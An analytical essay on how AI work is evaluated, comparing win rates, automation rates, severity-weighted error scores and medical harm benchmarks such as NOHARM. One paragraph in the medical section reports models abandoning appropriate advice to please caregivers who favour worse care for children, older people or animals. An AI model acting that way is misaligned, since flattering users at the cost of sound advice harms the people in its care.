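The more serious gap is that the graders didn't rate the professionals' work on the same four-point scale, so there is no human catastrophic rate to compare with the model's. GPT-5 was worse if the professionals did catastrophic work in 1% of tasks, but it may well have been safer if they did so in 4%. The professionals' work may also be cleaner than an ordinary first draft, because each task went through an average of five reviews and its author revised it in response.

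Newer models lose less often, which probably means less bad work. If GPT-5.5's 84.9% includes ties and its losses have the same mix of severity as GPT-5's, it would lose about 15 in 100 comparisons, and fewer than 1 in 200 comparisons would be a catastrophic loss. But the mix may have changed. A model that has learned to fix black squares and follow instructions loses fewer comparisons over trivial flaws, so its remaining losses could be worse on average. OpenAI would have to repeat the severity grading to find out.

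The category "catastrophic" also covers a wide range of errors. It includes both insulting a customer and giving advice that injures one, though the first might lead to an apology and the second to a lawsuit. A tax partner would also struggle to classify a letter with the wrong filing year. It is much worse than a rambling answer, because the client may act on it, but it isn't dangerous in the way a wrong diagnosis is.

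### Whether a client would accept the work

Other evaluators test whether the AI's work meets a set standard. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, most of them bought from workers on the online marketplace Upwork. The index is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

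Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's and give it one of three scores:

1. It fails: a reasonable client wouldn't accept it, or it doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's work.
2. It meets the standard: it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It exceeds the standard: it also beats the freelancer's work on overall quality.

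The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or about 1.2%, so it succeeded mostly on the cheaper ones.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% in GDPval, but this is weak evidence that they would agree on work near the borderline. Nearly every project failed, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex.

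Scores have risen quickly since then. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the summer of 2026, reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 had completed 16.1% of projects. That figure was provisional. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, and that the rate would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now puts Fable 5 at 15.8%, Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Scale Labs' official leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, also has Fable 5 first at 15.8%.

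Better models explain only part of the rise. In the newer runs, a second AI agent criticized each piece of work and sent it back for revision, and the budget per project rose from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The change is reasonable because a company would want the stronger setup, but it makes the 2025 and 2026 scores less comparable.

One failure among the newer results shows why it matters how easily people notice an error. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Someone who looked only at the picture would have approved it, and might not have learned of the problem until a builder opened the model.

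The automation rate counts this failure the same as a file that won't open. In the original test, 17.6% of the AI's deliverables had corrupt, empty or unusable files, and 35.7% were incomplete, for example a video lasting 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. These failures waste time, but no client would use an empty file by mistake. A low automation rate could therefore mean only that the client will often have to hire someone else, not that the AI is dangerous to use without review.

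For the index, Mazeika and colleagues audited every AI deliverable that evaluators had marked as successful, a check that GDPval lacks. They did this because so little work passes that a few false passes would distort the results. They checked whether the work met the standard, but did not look specifically for severe errors. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes judging each project, which is long enough to spot a childish drawing but perhaps not to find a wrong formula in a spreadsheet.

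Outsiders can't easily repeat the evaluation, since 230 of the 240 projects are private to keep models from training on them. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page labels the benchmark "Not enough info."

### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch came closer to the conditions of a real job by giving models its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October test, in which six models attempted 11 tasks such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The models had to find the relevant context and use the right tools, as an employee would. AI had failed all the tasks when Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried earlier to hand over his own work.

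*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a rubric, a list of things that good work should contain. But Epoch's answer to whether AI could do these jobs was "not yet." In a follow-up article on a new round in November, which included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

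A score of 65% is compatible with that verdict because a rubric average lets many small successes make up for one fatal failure, unless a separate rule fails the whole piece for it. A chart might have the right title, colors, labels and source note but plot the wrong column of data. It could meet four of five rubric items, and an editor would still send it back. When Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for freelance projects, they also found that work could satisfy the listed items and still fall short of professional standards, so they had evaluators judge each project as a whole.

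Epoch's results are useful because the people who set the standard know exactly what they would do with the work. But 11 tasks at one research group are a small sample. A model could also fall short of the standard either because it made a dangerous error or because its writing needed an hour of editing. The partner at the accounting firm would have to check the tax advice itself in the first case, but might only need to edit each letter quickly in the second.

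### How much of the gap comes from the tasks

In 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. This gap does not by itself prove that comparisons overstate AI's ability or that stricter standards measure it more accurately.

But the automation rate is also a kind of win rate. Mazeika and colleagues point out that it equals the probability that the AI wins or ties against the freelancer when both are judged by the standards used to rank AI agents against each other. Both figures therefore come from comparing GPT-5's work with a professional's. The main difference in scoring is that work on the Remote Labor Index must also be acceptable to a client, whereas an AI can win a GDPval comparison with unusable work if the professional's is worse.

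The severity grades for GPT-5's work help show how much that difference matters. In at most 18% of comparisons, GPT-5's work lost and the second graders called it bad or catastrophic. If all its winning and tied work was fit for use, at least 82% of its GDPval work was usable, so grading for acceptability instead of preference would have raised its score. Even if half its winning work were unusable, its score would still be above 60%. No plausible change of metric would lower it to 1.7%, so most of the gap must come from the tasks and test conditions.

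Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* similarly attributes the difference between the two benchmarks to the content and context of the tasks. GDPval tasks tend to call for documents, spreadsheets and slides, while a typical freelance project might call for a 3D model, an animation and a set of matching drawings. When AI agents succeeded on the Remote Labor Index, the work was often closer to what language models do well, such as writing reports or coding a data visualization. They also did well on some audio and image projects.

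Task length is a less convincing explanation. On GDPval, models win less often on tasks that take people longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as human completion time increased. A musician can transcribe a short recording quickly, and current models can't, while some digital art that takes a person hours takes a model minutes.

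Models can also score highly on tests that don't compare them with a professional. One test in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* measures whether agents can complete tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take several hours. Sonnet 5.5, the leading model, scores 75.5%. Comparing this with the Remote Labor Index suggests that models score higher on office work than on freelance design under more than one kind of scoring, but the comparison is loose because Sonnet 5.5 is newer than the models on that index.

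The gap within Epoch's results comes from the measure, because its staff judged the same tasks in two ways. The leading models scored about 65% on the rubric but did not meet the standard for an employee. The difference between 39% and 1.7%, by contrast, comes mostly from the choice of task.

The accounting firm should therefore not rely on either number. Accountants are among GDPval's 44 occupations, and a tax letter is much more like GDPval's tasks than like a bathroom redesign, so agents' failure on most freelance projects gives the partner little reason to distrust AI letters. But a high score on GDPval wouldn't justify sending the letters without reading them.

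### Tracking progress and authorizing use

Defenders of win rates can fairly reply that they were never meant to decide when to hand a task to an AI. Patwardhan and colleagues present GDPval as a way to help track the progress of AI models. They wanted to measure what AI could do before it spread through the economy, because figures on adoption and growth arrive late. Their main estimate of savings assumes that an expert reviews each output, and they warn that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

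A measure can be badly wrong about the level of performance and still be useful for comparing models. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. On newer models the judge passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's where people passed 8.33%. Yet it ranked the models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Its results would have helped someone asking which model had improved, but misled a client deciding whether to accept the work.

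The rise in win rate from 47.6% to roughly 74% is good evidence that AI work improved relative to the same professionals' work. It would support trying AI on more tasks, or having it write first drafts that someone then checks. Removing the check would also require a count of severe errors.

OpenAI could count them without an entirely new test. Its graders could apply the four severity categories to every piece of work, including the AI's wins and everything the professionals produced, without knowing who made it. The accounting firm could do the same with the 100 pairs of letters it has already compared.

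## How severity is measured: tiers, weights, gates and the tail

Suppose the accounting firm rechecks its 100 pairs of letters for mistakes. It would list the errors in each letter, assign each error a severity tier, such as minor, major or critical, and combine the results into a score. GDPval's graders instead put each whole piece of work into one of four categories, without listing its errors. How errors are combined can change which system looks better, even when everyone agrees on the errors.

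### One contract, three scores

A company wants an AI to read suppliers' contracts and list the clauses the company should object to. Two systems, C and D, each review the same contract three times, and a lawyer marks their errors. A clumsy or needless comment is a minor error and adds 1 penalty point. Missing a bad term, such as a five-day window for canceling before the contract renews, is a major error and adds 5. Missing a clause that makes the company liable without limit is a critical error and adds 25.

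| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 2 major, 4 minor (14 points) | 2 minor (2 points) |
| Second attempt | 3 major, 2 minor (17 points) | 1 minor (1 point) |
| Third attempt | 2 major, 4 minor (14 points) | 1 critical, 2 minor (27 points) |
| Average penalty | 15 | 10 |
| Attempts with no critical error | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Worst penalty | 17 | 27 |

A weighted sum adds up the penalty points. D wins by this measure, because two nearly perfect reviews make up for a disastrous one. A critical-error gate fails any review that contains a critical error, however good the rest is, so C wins. Worst-of-k scoring runs each system k times and keeps only its worst result. C wins again, with 17 penalty points to D's 27.

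The gate and the worst attempt can also rank C and D differently. If C's third review had let six bad terms through and contained no other errors, C's worst penalty would be 30. D would then win on the worst attempt, even though C would still have passed the gate every time.

The average is useful if the company wants to save time for a lawyer who corrects every review and would notice the missing clause. If nobody reads the reviews, the gate is more relevant. A weighted sum can also favor C, but only if a critical error subtracts more than 40 points.

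Worst-of-k scoring depends heavily on luck and on k. If D overlooks the clause in one attempt out of three on average, three attempts have a 30% chance of all including it, which would make D look almost flawless. More attempts give a system more chances to fail, so the worst of ten is not comparable with the worst of three. Still, three attempts are more likely to expose D's flaw than a single attempt, which would expose it only a third of the time.

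### Marking errors in translations

Translation researchers have scored errors by severity for years. Their best-known framework, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), was developed in EU research projects between 2012 and 2018. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) turned it into a scoring scheme and applied it to translations from the 2020 contest at WMT, the field's annual conference.

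Professional translators read each document in context and highlighted the errors, up to five in each short segment of text. They recorded what kind of error each one was, such as a mistranslation or a grammar mistake, and how severe it was. The weights were:

- 25 for a segment too garbled for anyone to mark its separate errors
- 5 for any other major error, meaning a real error of translation or grammar
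- 1 for a minor error, meaning a small imperfection
- 0.1 for a minor punctuation error
- 0 for a matter of taste

A segment's score is the sum of these weights, averaged over the annotators, so lower is better. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and kept 5, which best balanced a stable ranking against the ability to tell systems apart. That is a sensible way to choose a weight for ranking systems, but it doesn't mean that a mistranslation does five times as much harm as an awkward phrase.

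They also dropped the critical tier that many MQM schemes include, because what counts as critical often depends on the context and they expected raters of general text to draw the line subjectively. A firm testing an AI on one task is better placed to draw that line because it knows what the client will do with the work.

Error marking produced a very different ranking from the contest's original ratings. The English-to-German comparison covered three human translations and seven machine translations. The table gives each one's rank out of ten, with its penalty score in the last column.

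| | Original contest ratings | Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (0.75) |
| Human translation A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 (0.91) |
| Human translation P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 (1.41) |
| Best machine translation | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 (2.02) |

Linguists created translation P by rewording an existing translation as much as possible. Crowd workers seem to prefer literal translations, which are easier to check, while professionals could see that P was correct. For Chinese to English, the original ratings ranked one of the two human translations last of nine, while error marking ranked both at the top.

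But professionals using the simple 0–6 scale also ranked every human translation above every machine, and their rankings mostly matched those from error marking. Much of the change therefore came from hiring professionals. Error marking also records what went wrong, which an overall score does not. In the Chinese-to-English translations, the humans lost about half as many points as the machines for mistranslations but more points for omissions and for adding things that weren't in the original.

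The human lead in this study is also out of date for at least some languages. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators rated English-to-Japanese translations. When they saw three at a time, they gave the human version an average of 81.3 out of 100, below two AI systems with 83.2 and 82.6.

MQM remains one of the field's two standard methods, according to *Beyond Prompts* (2026). The other is Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark errors as minor or major without recording the type, then give the translation an overall score from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) used ESA for all but two of the language pairs that people evaluated. WMT (2026) planned a version of ESA for 2026 in which annotators compare translations side by side. In tests by Zouhar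 and colleagues, annotators took 53.7 seconds per segment when they saw three translations at once, down from 77.8 when they saw one, and they disagreed with each other slightly less.

The marks in ESA guide the overall score but don't determine it. This saves money when the aim is to rank systems, but a firm that needs to count severe errors should keep the marks.

Finding the errors may be the weakest step in measuring severity. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled translators working under a more detailed scheme found 90% of the errors that WMT's ESA annotators had marked, while the WMT annotators had marked only 21% of the errors the translators found. Some of the extra marks may be nitpicks, but weighting can't correct for a serious error that no annotator marked.

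### When one error sinks the work

Long documents can make a critical error almost disappear from a weighted score. *LQM* (2026), a recent variant of MQM, gives minor, major and critical errors weights of 1, 5 and 25, and adjusts for length:

score = 100 × (1 − total penalty / number of words)

Scores below zero count as zero. One critical error in a 25-word sentence reduces the score to 0, but the same error in a 2,500-word contract review leaves it at 99. Adjusting for length is reasonable when comparing sentences of different lengths, but the amount a company owes under an unlimited liability clause doesn't depend on the length of the review.

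A gate prevents this. Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, built one into a test of 223 professional tasks, such as responding to an acquisition offer. Each task has five mandatory criteria, five that are good to have and five that describe ideal work. An AI judge decides separately whether the work meets each one. The score is

0 if the work fails any mandatory criterion, and otherwise 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

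where g is the share of good-to-have criteria it meets and i is the share of ideal ones. Work that meets every mandatory criterion, four good-to-have criteria and two ideal ones scores 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.78. Work that meets 14 of the 15 criteria scores 0 if the one it fails is mandatory.

Maloo argues that some professional work is only as good as its weakest essential part. In one task, a manager needs a performance improvement plan for an engineer who once sued an employer. If the plan sets a goal that depends on colleagues' cooperation, the engineer can later argue in court that those colleagues refused to help, however good the rest of the plan is.

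Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 16 models tested, passing the gate on 27.9% of tasks. On the tasks it failed, it still met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria, so a plain average would have given it substantial credit for failed work. No professionals took the test, and they might often fail the gate too. Maloo also ran each model three times and kept its best run, the opposite of worst-of-three scoring, which is a fair way to measure what a model can do but the wrong choice for someone worried about its failures.

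*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a reversal like the one between C and D, using 406 tasks from simulated organizations. Claude Opus 5.5 met every required criterion on 50.7% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra on 39.4%, but Terra had the higher average weighted score, 76.1 to 67.5.

Both results are possible because Claude's failures were worse on average. If work that passed earned full marks, Claude's failed tasks averaged about 34% and Terra's about 61%. A company that throws away anything incomplete would prefer Claude, while one that finishes the AI's work by hand might prefer Terra. It is less clear which is safer to use without review, because work missing two-thirds of what it needs may be easier to spot than work missing one important thing.

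### Equal error rates, different tails

Researchers can also study the tail of an error distribution, meaning the rare errors at its severe end. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 models whose weights anyone can download. The study's severity scale runs from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A wrong middle name scores 1, the wrong year for a major event scores 2, citing the wrong law scores 3, and inventing a statute or a court case scores 4.

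Wang summarizes each model's tail with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes, since small ones far outnumber large ones:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm

N(m) is the number of errors with severity m or higher, a sets the overall number of errors, and b sets how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. Raising m by one point leaves a tenth as many errors if b is 1, and about a third as many if b is 0.5. A lower b means a larger share of the errors are severe.

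Wang proves that the error rate alone can't determine b. For any error rate and any b, the errors can be spread over the severity levels to produce that b. Changing b moves errors up or down the scale without adding or removing any, so two models can have the same error rate and very different tails. The proof is correct, but it only shows that such models could exist. Finding out whether real models differ in this way requires data.

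Wang reports that 85 of the 210 pairs of models had clearly different values of b even though their error rates were within 5 percentage points of each other. In the main example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of questions wrong, but b was 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral, so DeepSeek should have the worse tail.

This example is unsound because, in the full results, Wang fitted DeepSeek's b to all its errors but Ministral's only to errors of severity 2.5 or higher. Another table gives Ministral's b across all its errors as 0.534, which is lower than DeepSeek's. The two models would also make almost the same number of errors of severity 3 or higher per million questions, 4,261 for DeepSeek and 4,260 for Ministral. Ministral would make more errors of severity 2.5 or higher.

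Counting severe errors directly gives better support for Wang's general claim. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B had error rates of 60.7% and 59.2%, but Llama made three times as many errors of severity 3 or higher. Differences in such counts were statistically significant in 58 pairs of models with similar error rates. The largest ratio was about 3.5 to 1, well short of the tenfold difference Wang describes, but even a threefold difference would matter to a firm that sends out answers without reading them.

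These counts, though, depend on unreliable AI judges. Two judges scored each answer, with a third as a tiebreaker if their scores differed by more than a point. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, single AI judges reached 0.37, while human experts reached 0.66 on a sample of 519 answers. An expert also checked 340 answers that the judges had given a 2 and found that a third of them deserved 0 or 0.5. That share ranged from 15% to 55% across models, so some of the differences between models could come from the judging.

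The 85 pairs come from scores for 186,521 answers. Wang calls these human-consensus scores, but the paper doesn't explain how people produced them. The AI judges' scores give only 31 pairs.

Wang also set several tests in advance and reports the ones that failed. In one of these, merging the nine severity levels into five produced a ranking of models by b that had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original. The original ranking therefore depends on fine distinctions between severity levels, and in a pilot study the human rater rarely used several of the half-point levels.

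In another failed test, Wang tried to predict each model's severe errors on hard questions from its errors on easy ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and was never too high. The accounting firm therefore shouldn't use the number of small slips in routine letters to predict how often severe errors will occur in difficult cases.

Wang's scale also mostly measures how wrong an answer is, but a client cares how much harm the mistake does. An invented book scores 4 and a wrong year scores 2, though in a tax letter the wrong year could do far more damage.

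### Objections to scoring severity

Critics can reasonably say that severity weights are value judgments. No experiment can show how many clumsy comments are as bad as one missed liability clause, and published schemes differ. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives critical errors a weight of 10, while *LQM* gives them 25.

But leaving out the weights is a value judgment too, since a win rate counts every loss the same. It's more honest to publish the number of errors in each tier and the weight at which the ranking flips. In the contract example, that weight is 40, the equivalent of eight major errors. D ranks above C under both published weights, but a company that would rather accept eight bad terms than one unlimited liability should set a higher weight or choose C.

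Raters also disagree about severity. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, the harshest of the six Chinese-to-English raters gave about 1.8 times as many penalty points as the most lenient. Having the same people grade the AI's work and the staff's work helps, because a harsh rater is then harsh on both. Narrow definitions also help, because raters will agree more readily on whether a letter gives the wrong filing year than on whether it contains a serious error. Neither fix removes the problem for the rarest errors. If a test finds only two critical errors and the raters disagree about one, the measured rate could be off by half.

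A more serious problem is that a rubric may omit a harm its writers did not foresee. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used five AI judges to look for flaws in HealthBench Professional, a medical test with criteria written by physicians. By majority vote, the judges flagged 89.1% of the conversations as lacking a criterion that the request implied. They also flagged 55.9% of the criteria as too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing. The judges often disagreed about which criteria were flawed, so these figures are rough.

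The wording of criteria also affects scores. Some criteria gave full credit for doing "at least one of the following." When Dixit and Hosseini split these into separate items and divided the points among them, scores on the affected conversations fell by as much as 15.9 points. The six models they compared kept the same ranking after all these criteria were split, so, as with the AI judge of freelance projects, the scores are less reliable than the ranking.

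Error marking can catch some harms that nobody foresaw, because annotators can mark any problem they notice. The accounting firm could use a rubric for known dangers and also ask graders to search each letter for anything else that could hurt the client.

Gates have the opposite weakness, because they can fail good work over a trivial fault. In KWBench, one mandatory criterion in each task covers simple facts, such as the names of the people involved, so a missed name could give an otherwise excellent answer a score of zero. Long lists of requirements make this more likely. A system that meets each of 12 requirements 95% of the time will meet all 12 only 54% of the time, if its failures are independent. Wei and colleagues use about 12 criteria per task, but trivial faults don't explain most of the failures they found. Claude Opus 5.5 failed about 49% of tasks and missed at least one critical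 requirement on about 41% of all tasks.

A softer rule can also avoid the problem. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) passes a piece of work if it scores at least 85% overall and no part scores below 3 out of 5. A single failed check, such as a cited web page that won't load, lowers the score only if it matters to the work. This is fairer to the AI, but it relies on the judge to recognize which failed checks are serious.

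The accounting firm would do better to keep the gate but limit it to the few faults that would each, on their own, make the partner refuse to send the letter. The wrong filing year is one of these, unlike a misspelled street name.

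## Medicine: preference, accuracy and potential harm compared

Elhassan and colleagues have already run a check in medicine like the one the accounting firm needs. They used MOOVE, an online platform where more than 700 clinicians from over 28 countries judge AI answers. Each clinician picks the better of two answers and also scores both from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 means the answer could mislead or leaves out something important, and −2 means it is dangerous or badly misleading.

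### Preferred answers and safe answers

The researchers converted the votes into Bradley-Terry scores. They separately calculated each model's failure rate, the share of its ratings that were −1 or −2. The table gives both figures for six of the 12 models in their results.

| Preference rank | Model | Preference score | Failing harmlessness ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% |
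| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% |
| 3 | DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% |
| 11 | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% |
| 12 | GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, clinicians would prefer GPT-OSS to Llama 3.3 about 79% of the time, although GPT-OSS failed more than twice as often. Across all 12 models, the figures in the paper's table show almost no relationship between preference and failure, although the paper reports a correlation of about −0.6 in a chart of the two measures.

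Some of the gaps between models arise because they were tested on different cases. Clinicians failed 90% of the AI answers about electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity, but only 0.5% of those in endocrinology. Models that can read images, such as GPT-4o, answered the ECG cases, which makes their results look worse. GPT-OSS had no image cases, so ECGs can't explain its 18%, but its other cases may have been harder than Llama's.

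Comparing scores within each pair of answers avoids this problem, because both answers address the same case and the same clinician scores them. In about 5,160 such comparisons, clinicians preferred the answer they had scored as more harmful only 4% of the time. In another 42%, they gave both answers the same score for harmlessness. When they scored one answer as safer, they preferred it about 93% of the time.

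That result supports expert preference more than the paper's title suggests. It may overstate the support, since a clinician who likes an answer may score it generously on everything. But if clinicians usually pick the safer of two answers, the unequal cases probably explain much of the mismatch between models.

Elhassan and colleagues propose a corrected ranking, which reverses a vote whenever the clinician preferred the answer they had scored lower on harmlessness or accuracy. This removes the contradictions, but a win still doesn't mean the answer is safe. A hospital would need the failure rates, preferably for each specialty.

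The researchers also found that length, clarity and completeness predicted a clinician's vote slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. They call the first three surface features, which is fair for length but less so for completeness, because an answer that leaves out a needed blood test is both incomplete and unsafe.

Preference is a worse guide when the person judging has no medical training. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested what models do when a caregiver favors an inferior option for a child, an older person or an animal. Among cases where a model first gave appropriate advice and then switched to inappropriate care, 78% to 91% of the switches, depending on the model, carried moderate or severe potential harm. The caregiver might well have rated the new advice higher.

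### Counting the harm in medical advice

Wu and colleagues leave preference out altogether. Their benchmark, NOHARM, lists what a doctor could do in each case and how much harm would follow from doing it or leaving it out. They built and scored it in five steps:

1. Cases: At Stanford Health Care, a primary care doctor can send a specialist a written question about a patient, and the specialist answers from the medical record. Physicians started from 4,356 of these consultations and chose 100, ten in each of ten specialties. They altered the details so that nobody could identify the patients.
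2. Actions: Eight language models proposed good and bad things that a doctor might do in each case. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic.
3. Appropriateness: Three physicians, including at least two specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 to 9 means a doctor should do it, so leaving it out is an omission. A rating of 1 to 3 means a doctor shouldn't, so recommending it is an error of commission. Ratings of 4 to 6 are uncertain.
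4. Severity: The ends of the scale, 1 and 9, mean that an error could do severe harm. Ratings of 2 and 8 mean moderate harm, and 3 and 7 mean mild harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Otherwise it drops to moderate.
5. Grading: An AI grader picks out the actions in each written answer and matches them to the list. On 1,410 such judgments, its agreement with physicians was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Physicians agreed with each other at 0.78.

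In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She wants to continue treatment, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised canceling that dose and urgently referring her to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro said it was reasonable to proceed with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent a reaction. Both answers are fluent and organized, so someone without the relevant training could easily prefer the wrong one.

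The researchers tested 20 prominent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. For comparison, the researchers also scored a doctor who does nothing, which could cause severe harm in 37% of cases.

A system could make a severe omission only in the 37% of cases where the specialists unanimously identified an action whose absence could do severe harm. The worst system's overall rate of severe errors was 24.6%. If omissions made up more than 80% of those errors, as they did across all the systems, then it left out something critical in more than half of the cases where that was possible, and the overall rate understates that risk.

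The researchers then added ten variants of each case, changing details that specialists agreed should not affect the advice. Every system did worse on the variants. A clinic that tested a system only on tidy patient descriptions would therefore overestimate the quality of the advice it would get.

### Does an unstated step count as an omission?

NOHARM's rates depend on how strictly the grader reads an answer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it often counts an action as omitted when the answer only implies it. For example, if an AI advises starting a drug that can damage the kidneys but doesn't mention the routine blood tests that go with it, a physician reading the advice would probably order them anyway. Many of the omissions involved counseling and follow-up, which the people and systems answering may not have treated as part of the task.

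This is a strong objection to treating 24.6% as the rate at which patients would be harmed. It is a weaker objection to the ranking of systems, which changed little when the researchers excluded one category of action at a time. On the other hand, the unanimity rule lowers the count of severe errors. If two specialists rate an omission as severe and the third rates it as moderate, NOHARM records a moderate error.

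How strictly to grade an answer depends on who will use it. A physician can recognize the need for a blood test that the answer omits, but a patient who follows the advice literally can't, and neither can software that turns it into orders. Strict grading is therefore closer to unreviewed use, and more generous grading to use by a physician. A hospital could grade the same answers both ways to see how much of the measured harm depends on whether the reader fills the gaps.

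A similar problem affects tests of triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) applied a widely reported triage test to six leading models. On the four cases behind the test's main result, models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time in the original format and 50% of the time when they answered in free text. But all the free-text failures recommended care the same day, and most were conditional plans that depended on the patient's reply. Whether these failures count as dangerous depends on whether the patient would have replied and how quickly the condition would have worsened.

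### Physicians with an AI to consult

To test whether AI improves physicians' own plans, Wu and colleagues recruited 101 US physicians in general fields such as internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases, two under each of three conditions. In one, they could search the internet and use standard references but not AI. In another, they could also chat with GPT-5.4, and in the third, they could use anything they liked.

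The AI grader scored all 606 plans by the same rules it used for the AI systems. The main score, called F1, combines two measures:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the plan's recommendations that are appropriate, and R is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes. Both count severe items 24 times as much as mild ones and moderate items eight times as much. If a case calls for one severe-tier action and six moderate ones, a plan that misses only the severe-tier action has an R of 48/72, or 0.67. If everything in the plan is appropriate, its F1 is 0.80. So is the F1 of an equally appropriate plan that includes the severe-tier action but misses three moderate ones. F1 has no critical-error gate, so a good score doesn't rule out a severe omission.

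Physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI. The difference was larger between those who actually used it and those who didn't, although that could partly reflect which physicians chose to use it and on which cases. But even physicians who used AI scored below leading models working alone. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Those who chatted with it sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and sending more wasn't associated with a better plan.

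Supporters of unreviewed AI can take this as evidence that physicians who review an AI's advice discard good recommendations. It fits Emanuel and Baker-Butler's claim that reviewers sometimes make care worse. If the task is to produce a complete list of recommendations, the average supports letting the strongest models answer alone.

The same study gives a reason to keep the physician. Wu and colleagues calculated that if physicians had added every suggestion from GPT-5.4 to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as the physicians had used it. Physicians must therefore have contributed appropriate actions that the AI had missed and that would be lost without them, but they combined the two sources poorly.

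The study also had physicians write their own plans, so an AI suggestion had no effect unless they added it. This differs from reviewing a finished AI plan, where the physician, like the accounting partner reading a draft letter, has to remove anything unwanted. Useful suggestions would more often stay in the plan, but so would harmful ones that the reviewer overlooked. To settle whether review helps, researchers would need to have physicians edit complete AI plans and make the same before-and-after count as the accounting firm.

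A second AI could also do the reviewing. Wu and colleagues tried having a model revise its own answer, having one model revise another's in a chain, and having a final model combine the answers of a group. Review by a different model improved the F1 score by 2.6 points more than self-review did, probably because different models make partly different mistakes. But some combinations did worse than a single model, and the gains depended on a strong model in the final position.

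The evidence doesn't yet justify replacing physician review with an AI reviewer, though one could read every piece of advice at little cost and would be attractive to a clinic that can't afford full review by physicians. A higher average F1 could come from adding many moderate items while the same severe omissions remain, and models from different companies may overlook the same rare danger. The clinic would need to know how many severe errors remain after the second model's review.

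### Missed emergencies and needless visits

Two systems with the same accuracy score can make opposite kinds of error. Suppose 100 patients describe their symptoms to a triage system, and half of them need to see a doctor. A system that wrongly sends ten healthy patients to the clinic is 90% accurate and wastes ten appointments. A system that wrongly tells ten sick patients to stay home is also 90% accurate, but one of those patients could die.

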